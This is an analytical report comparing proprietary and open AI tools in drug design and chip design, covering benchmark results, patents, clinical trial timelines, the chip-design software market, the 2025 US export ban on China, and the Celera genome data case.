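The comparison also depends on how accurate a prediction must be to count as a success. Researchers use DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted contact between two proteins matches the real one. OpenDDE's headline figures include any prediction that scores above 0.23, meaning it is roughly right, while Isomorphic's 2.3-fold gain over AlphaFold 3 includes only predictions above 0.8, which are nearly exact. When Jang and colleagues applied the stricter threshold to 170 antibody cases, OpenDDE succeeded in 29.4% and AlphaFold 3 in 24.7%, a ratio of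 only 1.2. If IsoDDE's 2.3-fold advantage carried over to those cases, it would succeed in about 57%, nearly twice as many as OpenDDE, but it might not carry over because Isomorphic used a different set of structures.

OpenDDE also did worse when outside researchers tested it. Jang and colleagues got a success rate of 59.4% on the collection where Hua and colleagues reported 70.0%, though the two groups may have used different settings, such as how many structures they generated for each case. OpenDDE often generates a good structure but doesn't rank it first. Using the known answer to pick the best of its attempts would raise its success rate on that collection from 70.0% to 81.9%, and to more than 90% with hundreds of random starts. Drug designers don't have the answer, so more accurate ranking could improve the model considerably even if its structures stayed the same.

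For small molecules, the kind of drug usually taken as a pill, OpenDDE performs worse than even AlphaFold 3. Jang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 15.6% of the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, compared with 28.9% for AlphaFold 3. Hua and colleagues say they concentrated on antibodies and other proteins and did not optimize the model for small molecules. The best of the newer public models that Jang and colleagues tested, ESMFold2, reached 27.8%. More than two years after AlphaFold 3 appeared, these models had only roughly caught up with it on the least familiar cases, and IsoDDE reportedly does more than twice as well.

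| Ability | Leading system | Open follower | Time between them | How equal they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General co-folding | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | Similar design, probably weaker on antibodies |
| Antibodies | IsoDDE, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 | 5 months | Claimed equal, but a gap remained |
| Unfamiliar small molecules | IsoDDE, February 2026 | None in the September 2026 tests | At least 7 months | OpenDDE scored below AlphaFold 3 |

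Five months is therefore closer to a minimum than an average. The real lead is probably longer, because Isomorphic could use IsoDDE before announcing it and has since improved on the published version that OpenDDE's developers were trying to match.

But open developers can build on each other's work. Hua and colleagues started from earlier open models and used training data that other groups had published. Training took about 414,000 hours of processor time, which would cost around $830,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but many companies and some universities could afford it.

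Researchers can also combine open models. Jang and colleagues trained small networks to translate one model's table of paired units into another's, then averaged the tables from four models. This raised OpenDDE's success rate on the 170 antibody cases from 59.4% to 68.2% without retraining the models. But one of the four was AlphaFold 3, so a drug company could not simply copy the whole method. Isomorphic can use any of these open improvements without contributing any in return, which helps it stay ahead.

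### Secret training data

Nobody outside Isomorphic can tell how much of IsoDDE's advantage comes from better methods. A model could do well at predicting where a molecule binds to a protein by copying the answer for a nearly identical molecule bound to the same protein in its training data. Runs N' Poses guards against this by sorting cases by their similarity to public structures. But if IsoDDE also trained on private structures, a case unlike any public structure might still closely resemble one in its training data.

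Isomorphic gave a cutoff date for its training data but did not say what the data were, so Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison of models that predict binding strength. They argue that any difference in scores might only reflect a difference in data.

Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, raised the same concern, noting that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data. If Corso is right, other groups can probably close the gap through better engineering. Otherwise, they may have to obtain similar data first, and the imitation lag could be much longer.

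OpenDDE also doesn't do everything IsoDDE does. It predicts structures, but Hua and colleagues say they still have to develop or validate other abilities, including predicting binding strength and designing new molecules. A company that wants to rank 10,000 candidate drugs by how tightly they bind has to use another tool.

Boltz-2, which is free to use, predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. STORM, a model that Pandit and colleagues built at Stanford, matched or beat Boltz-2 on several tests and ran more than 100,000 times faster. It learns from 1.7 million past measurements of binding strength and doesn't use three-dimensional structure. A small team can therefore match a much larger model on one task. But IsoDDE has the highest published scores on several of the same tests.

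### Turning five months into twenty years

A company that loses its lead in software can keep what it found while it was ahead. Suppose a company has a better model for five months and uses it to find ten promising drugs that no rival would have found. It files for patents on all ten before an equally good open model appears. A patent on a molecule generally lasts 20 years from the date of the application, so these patents would last 48 times as long as the company's lead in software.

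Suppose that testing and approval take 12 of the patents' 20 years, and that each of the ten molecules has an 8% chance of reaching the market, about the usual rate for drugs that enter human trials. On average, 0.8 of the ten will be approved. If an approved drug earns $1 billion a year for the remaining eight years, it brings in $8 billion, but to an investor who wants a 10% annual return, that income is worth only $1.7 billion today. The ten patents together are then worth about $1.4 billion, before the cost of any trials. That is a lot of money for a five-month lead, but there is a 43% chance that none of the ten will be approved.

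Patent law makes the example harder to carry out. To be patented, a molecule must be new and not obvious to a skilled chemist. The application must explain how to make and use it, and the claimed use must be believable. Neither US nor European law requires human trials before a company files, but a computer's prediction of strong binding may not persuade an examiner. Companies normally make the molecule and test it in a laboratory before filing.

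This laboratory work doesn't necessarily erase the lead, because rivals have to do it too. If each company needs three months in the laboratory, the one that designed its molecule five months earlier still files five months earlier. But a rival with a faster laboratory could catch up. Johnson & Johnson runs the experiments under an agreement that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in January, so the speed of Isomorphic's software matters less if its designs have to wait for Johnson & Johnson's chemists.

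Patents are also narrower than the example implies. They protect a molecule, or a group of closely related ones, and usually leave rivals free to design a different molecule for the same protein. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected Amgen's attempt to claim every antibody that attached to a certain part of a protein and blocked it. Amgen had described 26 such antibodies, which the court held was not enough for others to make the whole class without a lot of trial and error. An early lead in antibody design would therefore secure patents on particular antibodies and leave the rest for competitors with OpenDDE.

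Courts in the US and Britain have also ruled that an inventor must be human. A company whose software designs a molecule with little human involvement might have trouble naming an inventor. Isomorphic's chemists work closely with the engine, so this may not be a serious obstacle for now.

The rule against patenting obvious inventions could favor the leader. Patent examiners judge whether a molecule would have been obvious to skilled chemists when the company filed. Once every chemist has a model that readily suggests a molecule, an examiner might consider it obvious. A company that files while its model is still exclusive is less likely to face this objection. Courts have not settled how such models affect the standard, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

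Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Until then, a rival with a newly released open model can't see what the leader has claimed, and may spend a year developing a molecule before discovering that someone else owns it.

### Years of trials

A patented molecule earns nothing from patients until regulators approve it. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, analyzed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval.

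| Stage | Average length (years) | Share of drugs that move on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 2.3 | 52 |
| Phase 2, usually the first real test of benefit | 3.6 | 29 |
| Phase 3, larger trials to confirm the benefit | 3.3 | 58 |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 | 91 |

Multiplying the four success rates gives about 8%, so roughly 13 drugs have to enter trials for one to reach patients. Those 10.5 years would remain a bottleneck even if a model could design perfect molecules instantly.

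The model could help more by preventing failures. If better molecules doubled the success rate in Phase 2 to 58%, about 16% of drugs would reach the market, and companies would need only six or seven candidates for each approval. But co-folding probably cannot do this. Many drugs fail in Phase 2 because the protein they block matters less to the disease than biologists had thought, and a molecule that fits that protein better would not solve the problem.

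The early record of AI-designed drugs fits this concern. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only four of ten succeeded in Phase 2, slightly better than the average of 29%, but with so few drugs the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. These drugs also came from older and very different AI methods, so their results are weak evidence about IsoDDE.

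Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is among the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the target protein and designed the molecule. In a 12-week trial published in 2025, patients with a lung-scarring disease who took the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, so larger trials must confirm the benefit. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, observed in a 2026 interview with an Isomorphic researcher that relatively few AI-designed medicines had reached patients despite billions of dollars of investment.

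Isomorphic had no drugs in human trials by mid-November 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in 2024 that trials would begin by the end of 2025. The company later gave late 2026 as the date, according to AgentScout (2026), which cites Reuters. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive laboratory and animal results for its own cancer and immune-disease programs and for its partners' programs, but it gave no data. A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean that the engine has failed, but faster design has not yet led to an earlier trial.

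### Who pays, and when

Isomorphic has raised money far faster than it has moved drugs into trials. It raised $600 million in the spring of 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). These rounds total $7.7 billion. The company declined to disclose its valuation, which pharmaphorum puts at an estimated $50 billion.

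The valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it isn't evidence of an excess return. If the first few drugs fail, much of that value could disappear. The valuation still makes the owners wealthy on paper years before any patient takes one of the drugs, and some owners could sell shares long before the trials end.

Not all of those owners are private. The May round included Singapore's state investment company Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, as well as Google's parent company, Alphabet (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Governments would therefore receive part of any future profit, somewhat as Aguirre proposed for AI companies in general, but only those that could afford to invest would get a share.

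Drug companies have been more cautious than investors. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million at the start of their partnership and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the work reaches certain goals. Novartis paid $37.5 million and promised up to $1.2 billion. Sumability's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Strikes $4.9 Billion in Drug Discovery Deals* reports these figures, though they add up to roughly $3 billion, well below the total in its headline. The two upfront payments come to $82.5 million, which is less than 3% of that $3 billion and about 1% of what Isomorphic has raised from investors.

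Goals in such deals typically range from choosing a final molecule to winning approval and reaching a certain level of sales. The largest payments usually come last, and most drugs fail before triggering them, so a company can announce a billion-dollar partnership and receive only a few tens of millions.

In November 2026 the American drug company Merck signed a similar deal for small molecules against a cancer target. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports an upfront payment of undisclosed size, further payments tied to progress, and royalties on sales. Merck will supply data for the engine and handle animal and human testing, manufacturing and marketing. It will receive molecular designs but, as far as the published terms show, not the engine itself.

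Isomorphic therefore sells its tool's output but keeps the tool to itself. Its bargaining power is limited, however, because Merck could use OpenDDE, Boltz-2 or its own chemists instead, and Merck has the trial staff and factories that Isomorphic lacks. In economic theory, whoever controls the slowest step can claim much of what a faster tool saves. The small upfront payments are consistent with that, though they may also reflect ordinary doubt about whether the drugs will work.

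Isomorphic is now trying to control more of that step. It plans to take some of its own drugs through early human trials before licensing them to larger companies, according to Fortune (2025). A drug that has passed a trial is a safer purchase than a design on a computer, so buyers should pay more for it. Isomorphic will use part of the $5 billion to build its capacity to run trials, and its agreement with Merck lets it share development costs in return for higher royalties.

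## Chip design: in-house tools and the three main software suppliers

Google has an in-house tool for laying out chips, called AlphaChip, much as Isomorphic has one for designing drugs. But most specialist software for chip design is commercially available, and nearly every chip company licenses it from the same few suppliers. Competitors therefore tend to have similar tools, unless someone stops one of them from licensing the software.

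A chip design may contain hundreds of thousands of standard cells, which are tiny logic elements, and a hundred or more macros, which are large fixed blocks, often of memory. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. Other software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and connects everything with wires.

If two macros that exchange a lot of data sit at opposite ends of the chip, signals arrive late and the chip has to run more slowly. If the macros leave only a narrow gap between them, the wires that have to pass through may not fit. Engineers find out how bad such problems are only after running the later steps, which can take hours. They also can't try every layout, because there are 10³⁹⁹ ways to put 133 macros on a grid of 1,000 squares if overlaps are allowed.

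### How AlphaChip learns to place blocks

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, producing many layouts and adjusting its choices according to their scores. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a board game that starts from an empty grid. The state, or position in the game, consists of the macros already on the grid, the connections between components, and the squares still available. Each action places the next macro on a square. The reward is zero until the last macro is in place, when the program scores the whole layout.

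Training requires a great many layouts, and a full evaluation of each would take far too long. AlphaChip therefore relies on quick substitutes for final quality, known as proxies. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested a version whose reward is the negative of this cost:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

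Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures the same for wires. The wire length is only an estimate. The usual method is to draw the smallest rectangle that contains each set of points to be connected, then add its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 units wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

A single score for 133 decisions provides little information about which ones were good. Google therefore pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from older chips before it starts on a new one. On Ariane, an open processor design, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained version reached in six.

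### What Google reports

Google uses AlphaChip mainly for its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that train and run AI models such as Gemini. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. According to the news site The Decoder, the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were 3.2% shorter than those in human experts' layouts for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products.

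In a blind comparison inside Google in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Outsiders can't check these results because, as Goldie and colleagues explain, the suppliers' standard licenses prohibit customers from publishing comparisons.

They also argue that Google would never put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. That is a fair point, and the growing number of blocks suggests that the TPU engineers were satisfied with the layouts. But engineers might adopt a layout because it is good enough and ready sooner. And if they used AlphaChip only on the blocks where it beat their own work, its average gain on those blocks would look impressive even if it did worse than they did on most of the others.

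AlphaChip is only partly proprietary. Google released the code in 2022 and a pre-trained model in 2024, but it has kept its TPU designs private, so rivals lack much of the training data they would want.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

Google's original paper, published in Nature in 2021, reported that its method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Nature also published an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who had reviewed the paper. Kahng later changed his mind and was senior author of a study that tested Google's method and found that it fell short. Nature then attached a warning to Google's paper in September 2023 and withdrew his commentary, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported.

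Another critic, Igor Markov, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google had withheld essential steps of the method and most of the data needed to reproduce it. According to Goldie and colleagues, Nature finished its investigation in April 2024 and found that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal removed its warning that September and published an addendum.

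Almost everyone involved has something at stake. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he was reviewing. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had outperformed. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company whose reputation depends on AlphaChip.

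Google had reasonable objections to the critics' first test. Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The group had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect training data, stopped training early and chosen designs for older manufacturing methods.

In the updated test, Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained model, 256 data-collecting processes and twice the recommended amount of training. They added designs for a modern 7-nanometer process. On Google's public Ariane example, they got a better score than Google's reference run, so they were probably running the program properly.

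AlphaChip still did poorly. On large designs, human experts beat it in five of six cases. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer of the bad ones over time, had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in six of the nine. The results for BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, show how misleading the proxy can be. Lower numbers are better in every column.

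| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Total signal delay beyond the limit (ns) | Power (mW) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 100 | 1,487 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 87 | 3,013 | 4,512 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.02 | 70 | 356 | 4,429 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 78 | 322 | 4,470 | – |

The human expert had the best timing despite the worst proxy cost, and annealing had the worst timing despite the best proxy cost. A program can therefore become very good at minimizing proxy cost, the goal of the game AlphaChip plays, and still produce a worse chip.

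The public tests can't settle how well AlphaChip works inside Google, where it trains on earlier TPUs and then lays out new ones. A model that Cheng and colleagues pre-trained themselves scored worse than Google's, so the training data may matter a great deal. Markov told DCD, a data center news site, that nobody can reproduce the Nature results without Google's proprietary data. Patrick Madden, another critic, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself.

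The evidence so far is against calling the released version superhuman. The claim that the in-house version is superhuman rests on Google's own measurements and its decision to use the layouts.

More recent research has moved toward the critics' view of the proxy. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) blame such programs' failure to match experts on rewards that concentrate on wire length, so they trained a reward model on expert layouts instead. This model helped a program perform about as well as experts on the designs it had learned from, but was less reliable on very different ones. In *DiversePlace*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) have their program keep several good layouts, because the one with the shortest estimated wires often isn't the least congested. In *A2Perf*, Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), several of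 them at Google DeepMind, treat the program's output as a first draft for human designers to refine.

A human layout also scored highest in a November 2026 test on a real industrial design, in which 99 macros filled 71% of an L-shaped area. Nova-Silicon Team (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, scored layouts from 0 to 100 for timing, congestion, wire length and use of space. An engineer's earlier layout scored 91.9. The company's specialist system, Nova-SI, averaged 58.0, with a best score of 81.1. The company designed both the system and the scoring, so any bias would probably have favored Nova-SI, which makes the human lead more convincing. But the test covered only one layout of one chip, and nobody recorded how long the engineer took.

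### How much a floorplan is worth

Even a perfect floorplanner would account for only a small part of a chip's advantage. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with an older 45-nanometer process, the least efficient layout of each design used 3% to 9% more power than the most efficient one. For the BlackParrot design, the slowest signal exceeded its 1.3-nanosecond limit by 0.097 nanoseconds in the human layout and by 0.230 nanoseconds in AlphaChip's, so the human layout could run about 10% faster (1.530 divided by 1.397).

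These gaps are between good and bad layouts of the same circuit, so an owner's lead over a competent rival would usually be smaller. Cadence's tool, which any licensed customer can use, produced the layout that used the least power for two of the three designs and the most for the third.

Changes to the circuit itself can matter far more. Google is reportedly developing a chip with part of Gemini's architecture built into the silicon. Its engineers project that the chip will produce 6 to 10 times as much text per unit of energy as the latest TPUs, according to James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*. Finished chips often fall short of such projections, but this one could fall short by more than half and still far exceed a 9% saving.

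Even an improvement of a few percent is valuable at Google's scale, so the tool helps most when its owner is already large. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports that the company is linking as many as a million TPUs and that electric power has become the bottleneck. If a better layout cut each chip's power use by 3%, the power supply for a million chips could run about 31,000 more. A startup that sold 1,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 31.

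The time saved is also limited. Google says AlphaChip replaces weeks or months of human effort. A whole chip normally takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). If floorplanning took two months of a 24-month project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by about 8%, the kind of result the bottleneck formula predicts.

### Can chips and AI improve each other?

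A much larger advantage could come from a loop in which better chips train better AI, which then designs better chips. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to build such a loop. In January 2026, less than two months after its launch, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*, 2026). The investors included the venture arm of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

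Ricursive has since released a language model that anyone can download. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes it as a general-purpose version of the proprietary model behind the company's chip-design platform and reports a score of 80.5 on a coding test, the best for an open American model. So Ricursive can train a model that writes code well, but neither the score nor the company's valuation is evidence that Ricursive's chips are better than anyone else's.

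Google has come closer to a working loop, since AlphaChip laid out parts of the TPUs that train Gemini. But a loop also requires the new chips to produce a better chip-design AI. AlphaChip's lead in wire length grew between the v5e and Trillium, and Google attributes its improvement to training on more chip blocks. AlphaChip would probably have improved if the same training had run on older chips, only more slowly.

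A startup called Architect Labs says it has shown, on a small scale, that AI can improve the chip it runs on. Two human architects wrote a specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the company's AI system designed and checked the circuit in under two weeks. AI models running on Redwood then found ways to speed it up, according to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after it leaves the factory, so each revision takes days. FPGAs are slower and less efficient than dedicated chips. The company's figure of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer is a projection for a version that hasn't been manufactured yet.

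Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that another design by AI agents, a processor called Frostbite, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83. These results are more impressive than a reduction in wire length, but a simple core is easy to outperform, and finished chips can differ from simulations.

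Manufacturing is the main limit on the loop's speed. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to make, package and install. If AI made design instantaneous, each turn of the loop would still take 12 months, so ten years would allow ten generations instead of four. If AI made each generation 10% better than it would otherwise have been, the total gain would be about 2.6-fold instead of 1.5-fold. That lead would be valuable but not runaway, and it assumes that factories have the capacity to make a new chip every year.

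The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has sold out its main advanced packaging lines, which join processors to fast memory, through 2027. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). A company with a new chip design would have to wait for packaging capacity or take it from its existing products.

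Google already develops chips quickly without a fully automatic loop. It introduced four eighth-generation TPU systems in 2026, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Google can also train AI on its own past chip designs, while newcomers like Ricursive lack designs to learn from. Huxiu points out that most real designs stay inside chip companies, which may see an AI company that makes its own chips as a competitor and refuse to share data with it.

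### Three suppliers

Most chipmakers have no equivalent of AlphaChip and depend on electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips. In 2024 Synopsys held 31% of the world market, Cadence 30% and Siemens 13%, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025). Since no other supplier can be larger than Siemens, the market's Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared market shares) is between 2,030 and about 2,370, which is highly concentrated by US standards.

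These suppliers profit by letting almost everyone use their tools. They have power over their customers because a chip company that loses its design software can't easily finish the designs it has started. The ban on publishing comparisons is a small example of this power. Cheng and colleagues needed Cadence's permission to publish the scripts that ran its software.

### The cut-off of China in 2025

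In late May 2025, the US government required the three suppliers to obtain a license for each sale of advanced design software to China, and they suspended sales and support there. The three dominated the Chinese market, according to Jacobs in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is based in the United States.

Washington withdrew the ban on 2 July, less than six weeks after imposing it, as part of a trade agreement. Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) reported that Siemens had confirmed restoring full access, and Synopsys expected to do the same within three business days. In return, China agreed to speed up export approvals for rare earths and other critical minerals, which many American industries need. The US concessions also included shipments of ethane and jet engines, so nobody can tell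 how much the software alone was worth.

China also had something to withhold, which limited how much the United States could demand. Denying access gives much less leverage against an opponent that can do the same.

The political leverage belonged to the government with legal authority over the software suppliers. The suppliers did not choose to withhold their software, and they stood to lose revenue by withholding it. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. Six weeks without Chinese sales would put about 2% of Synopsys's yearly revenue at risk. A permanent ban would cost it eight times as much and give Chinese customers a strong reason to pay for developing a substitute.

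Chinese chip designers could turn to domestic suppliers such as Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix. These companies lagged behind, particularly in tools for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use. The United States had also put Empyrean on a trade blacklist in December 2024, which could cut it off from technology it needs. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts Chinese suppliers' market share below 10%, but it also gives the wrong year for the trade talks.

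Six weeks is too short to show what a lasting ban would do, since it is a small fraction of the time it takes to design a chip. Reuters expected long-term restrictions to seriously hold back China's chip designers. Over several years, the effect on American suppliers might be just as important. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova describe Chinese efforts to replace or work around foreign design tools, and a slow decline in the American share of the market. But they consider staff shortages and poor enforcement of export rules more pressing threats to US economic security. An industry group for EDA companies helped fund their work.

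### General AI agents as chip designers

General AI agents could weaken the owners of specialist tools without copying those tools. If a chatbot company's model can design a chip from a written request, fewer customers will need a specialist tool.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom, suggests that this is beginning to happen. The partners sent the finished design to the factory after about nine months, half the usual time or less, according to Huxiu. AI doesn't account for all of that speed, because Broadcom has long experience with such chips. OpenAI had also hired Richard Ho, who formerly led Google's TPU work and was among those named on the original AlphaChip paper, as DCD reported. His departure from Google shows that a company with an in-house tool can still lose its best people.

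AI agents do less well in controlled tests. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four agents made 9,136 attempts to design or speed up circuits that run language models. The best two, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100, while Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 scored below 17. The score multiplies an agent's success rate at building correct circuits by its success rate at speeding them up, so an agent that succeeded half the time at each would score 25.

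Of 69 designs that had passed, 45 failed when Wang and colleagues retested them on new inputs or conditions. A typical fault left a wrong value in the circuit's memory that affected the output only several steps later. To fix such a mistake, a chipmaker may have to manufacture the chip again, whereas a software company can release an update. When the test software showed agents where the first wrong value was, the time they needed for each accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

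This test covers circuit code for FPGAs, not the physical layout of a chip. For layout, the Nova-Silicon Team compared its specialist, Nova-SI, with general agents on the same industrial design. The best general agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 31.2, compared with 58.0 for Nova-SI. But GPT-6 Astra's best layout scored 64.8, higher than several of Nova-SI's. A customer who can afford to run the general agent several times, and has a way to pick the best layout, would face a much narrower gap.

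General agents also need specialist software to do this work. All 19 layouts that agents completed with access to EDA tools were physically possible. When agents could only read and edit files, 9 of 12 layouts had macros that overlapped or crossed the chip's boundary, partly because these agents couldn't open some of the design data.

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much existing tools help AI models design circuits. Two general models designed circuits either directly or through high-level synthesis, in which the designer writes ordinary C++ code and a tool turns it into a circuit. Circuits made with the tool ran 2.3 times as fast on average as those designed directly, and 2.6 times as fast when the model then refined the tool's output itself. In one task, two short instructions to the tool produced a circuit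 that compared 256 items at once, while the same model working without the tool reached at most 32.

The tool also nearly eliminated the performance gap between the models. On six tasks, the weaker model achieved 40% of the stronger one's speedup without the tool and 95% with it. Each experiment ran only once, and direct design produced better results on some small circuits. Still, a company might do better with a cheap model and a license for a good EDA tool than with the best model alone.

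General agents look more dangerous to companies whose main product writes circuit code than to Synopsys or Cadence, at least for now. If thousands of agents run simulations and layout checks continuously, these two suppliers could sell many more licenses. The suppliers' position would weaken if agents learned to write equally good chip-design software, which is much harder than using it. OpenAI currently seems to see more value in cooperation, since it is developing a specialized chip-design model with Synopsys.

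## What happened when scientific data were closed or opened

Suppliers of chip-design software control a program, but in biology the scarce resource is often the data used to train a program. The 2025 ban on selling chip-design software to China was too short to show what people lose without a tool they need, but researchers have followed the effects of closed and open scientific data over much longer periods. Two of the cases are natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control changed who could see the data and when.

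### Celera's hold on human genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, began a rival effort in 1999, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped. By 2003 the public project had re-sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until it did, Celera was the only source for 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known.

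Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a license. These customers knew the same data would be free within about two years but, according to Venter, "didn't want to wait for it."

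*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) measured how Celera's control affected later research. Its simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

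Part of this gap predates Celera. Some public laboratories had prioritized genes with known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Shortfall after adjustment (% of the average for all genes) |
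|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Genes with at least weak evidence of a link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 35 |
| Genes with strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21 |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23 |

The adjustment removes more than half of the gap in papers but hardly changes the gap in weak evidence. It can't correct for a difference that earlier papers don't reflect, such as scientists' hunch that certain genes were uninteresting.

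Williams dealt with that problem by following each gene over time. Once a gene entered the public domain, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it per year than general trends would predict, an increase equal to 45% of the yearly average for all genes. The end of a contract doesn't change how interesting a gene is, so fixed differences between genes can't explain the rise. The rate also stayed higher for years. If scientists had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, it would have jumped and then fallen.

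A third test compares Celera's genes only with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was re-sequenced. The number of papers published each year on the two groups soon converged. But the genes that Celera controlled for an extra year were still about a year behind in the share with a known link to a trait when the data ended. The extra year of control may therefore have caused a lasting delay of about a year in research on those genes.

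Williams estimates the overall shortfall in later research and products at 20% to 30%. She cites a study of genetically engineered mice that found an effect of similar size. When the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on certain mice ended, citations to papers about those mice rose by 20% to 40% compared with citations to papers about other mice.

Research suffered even though Celera was willing to sell licenses. Suppose Pfizer has an idea for a diagnostic test based on one of Celera's genes. To get a license before developing the test, Pfizer has to describe the idea to Celera, which also makes gene-based products and could copy it. If Pfizer develops the test first, it has already spent the money when negotiations start, so Celera can demand more. One academic scientist told Williams she wasn't sure she could share the data with her graduate students.

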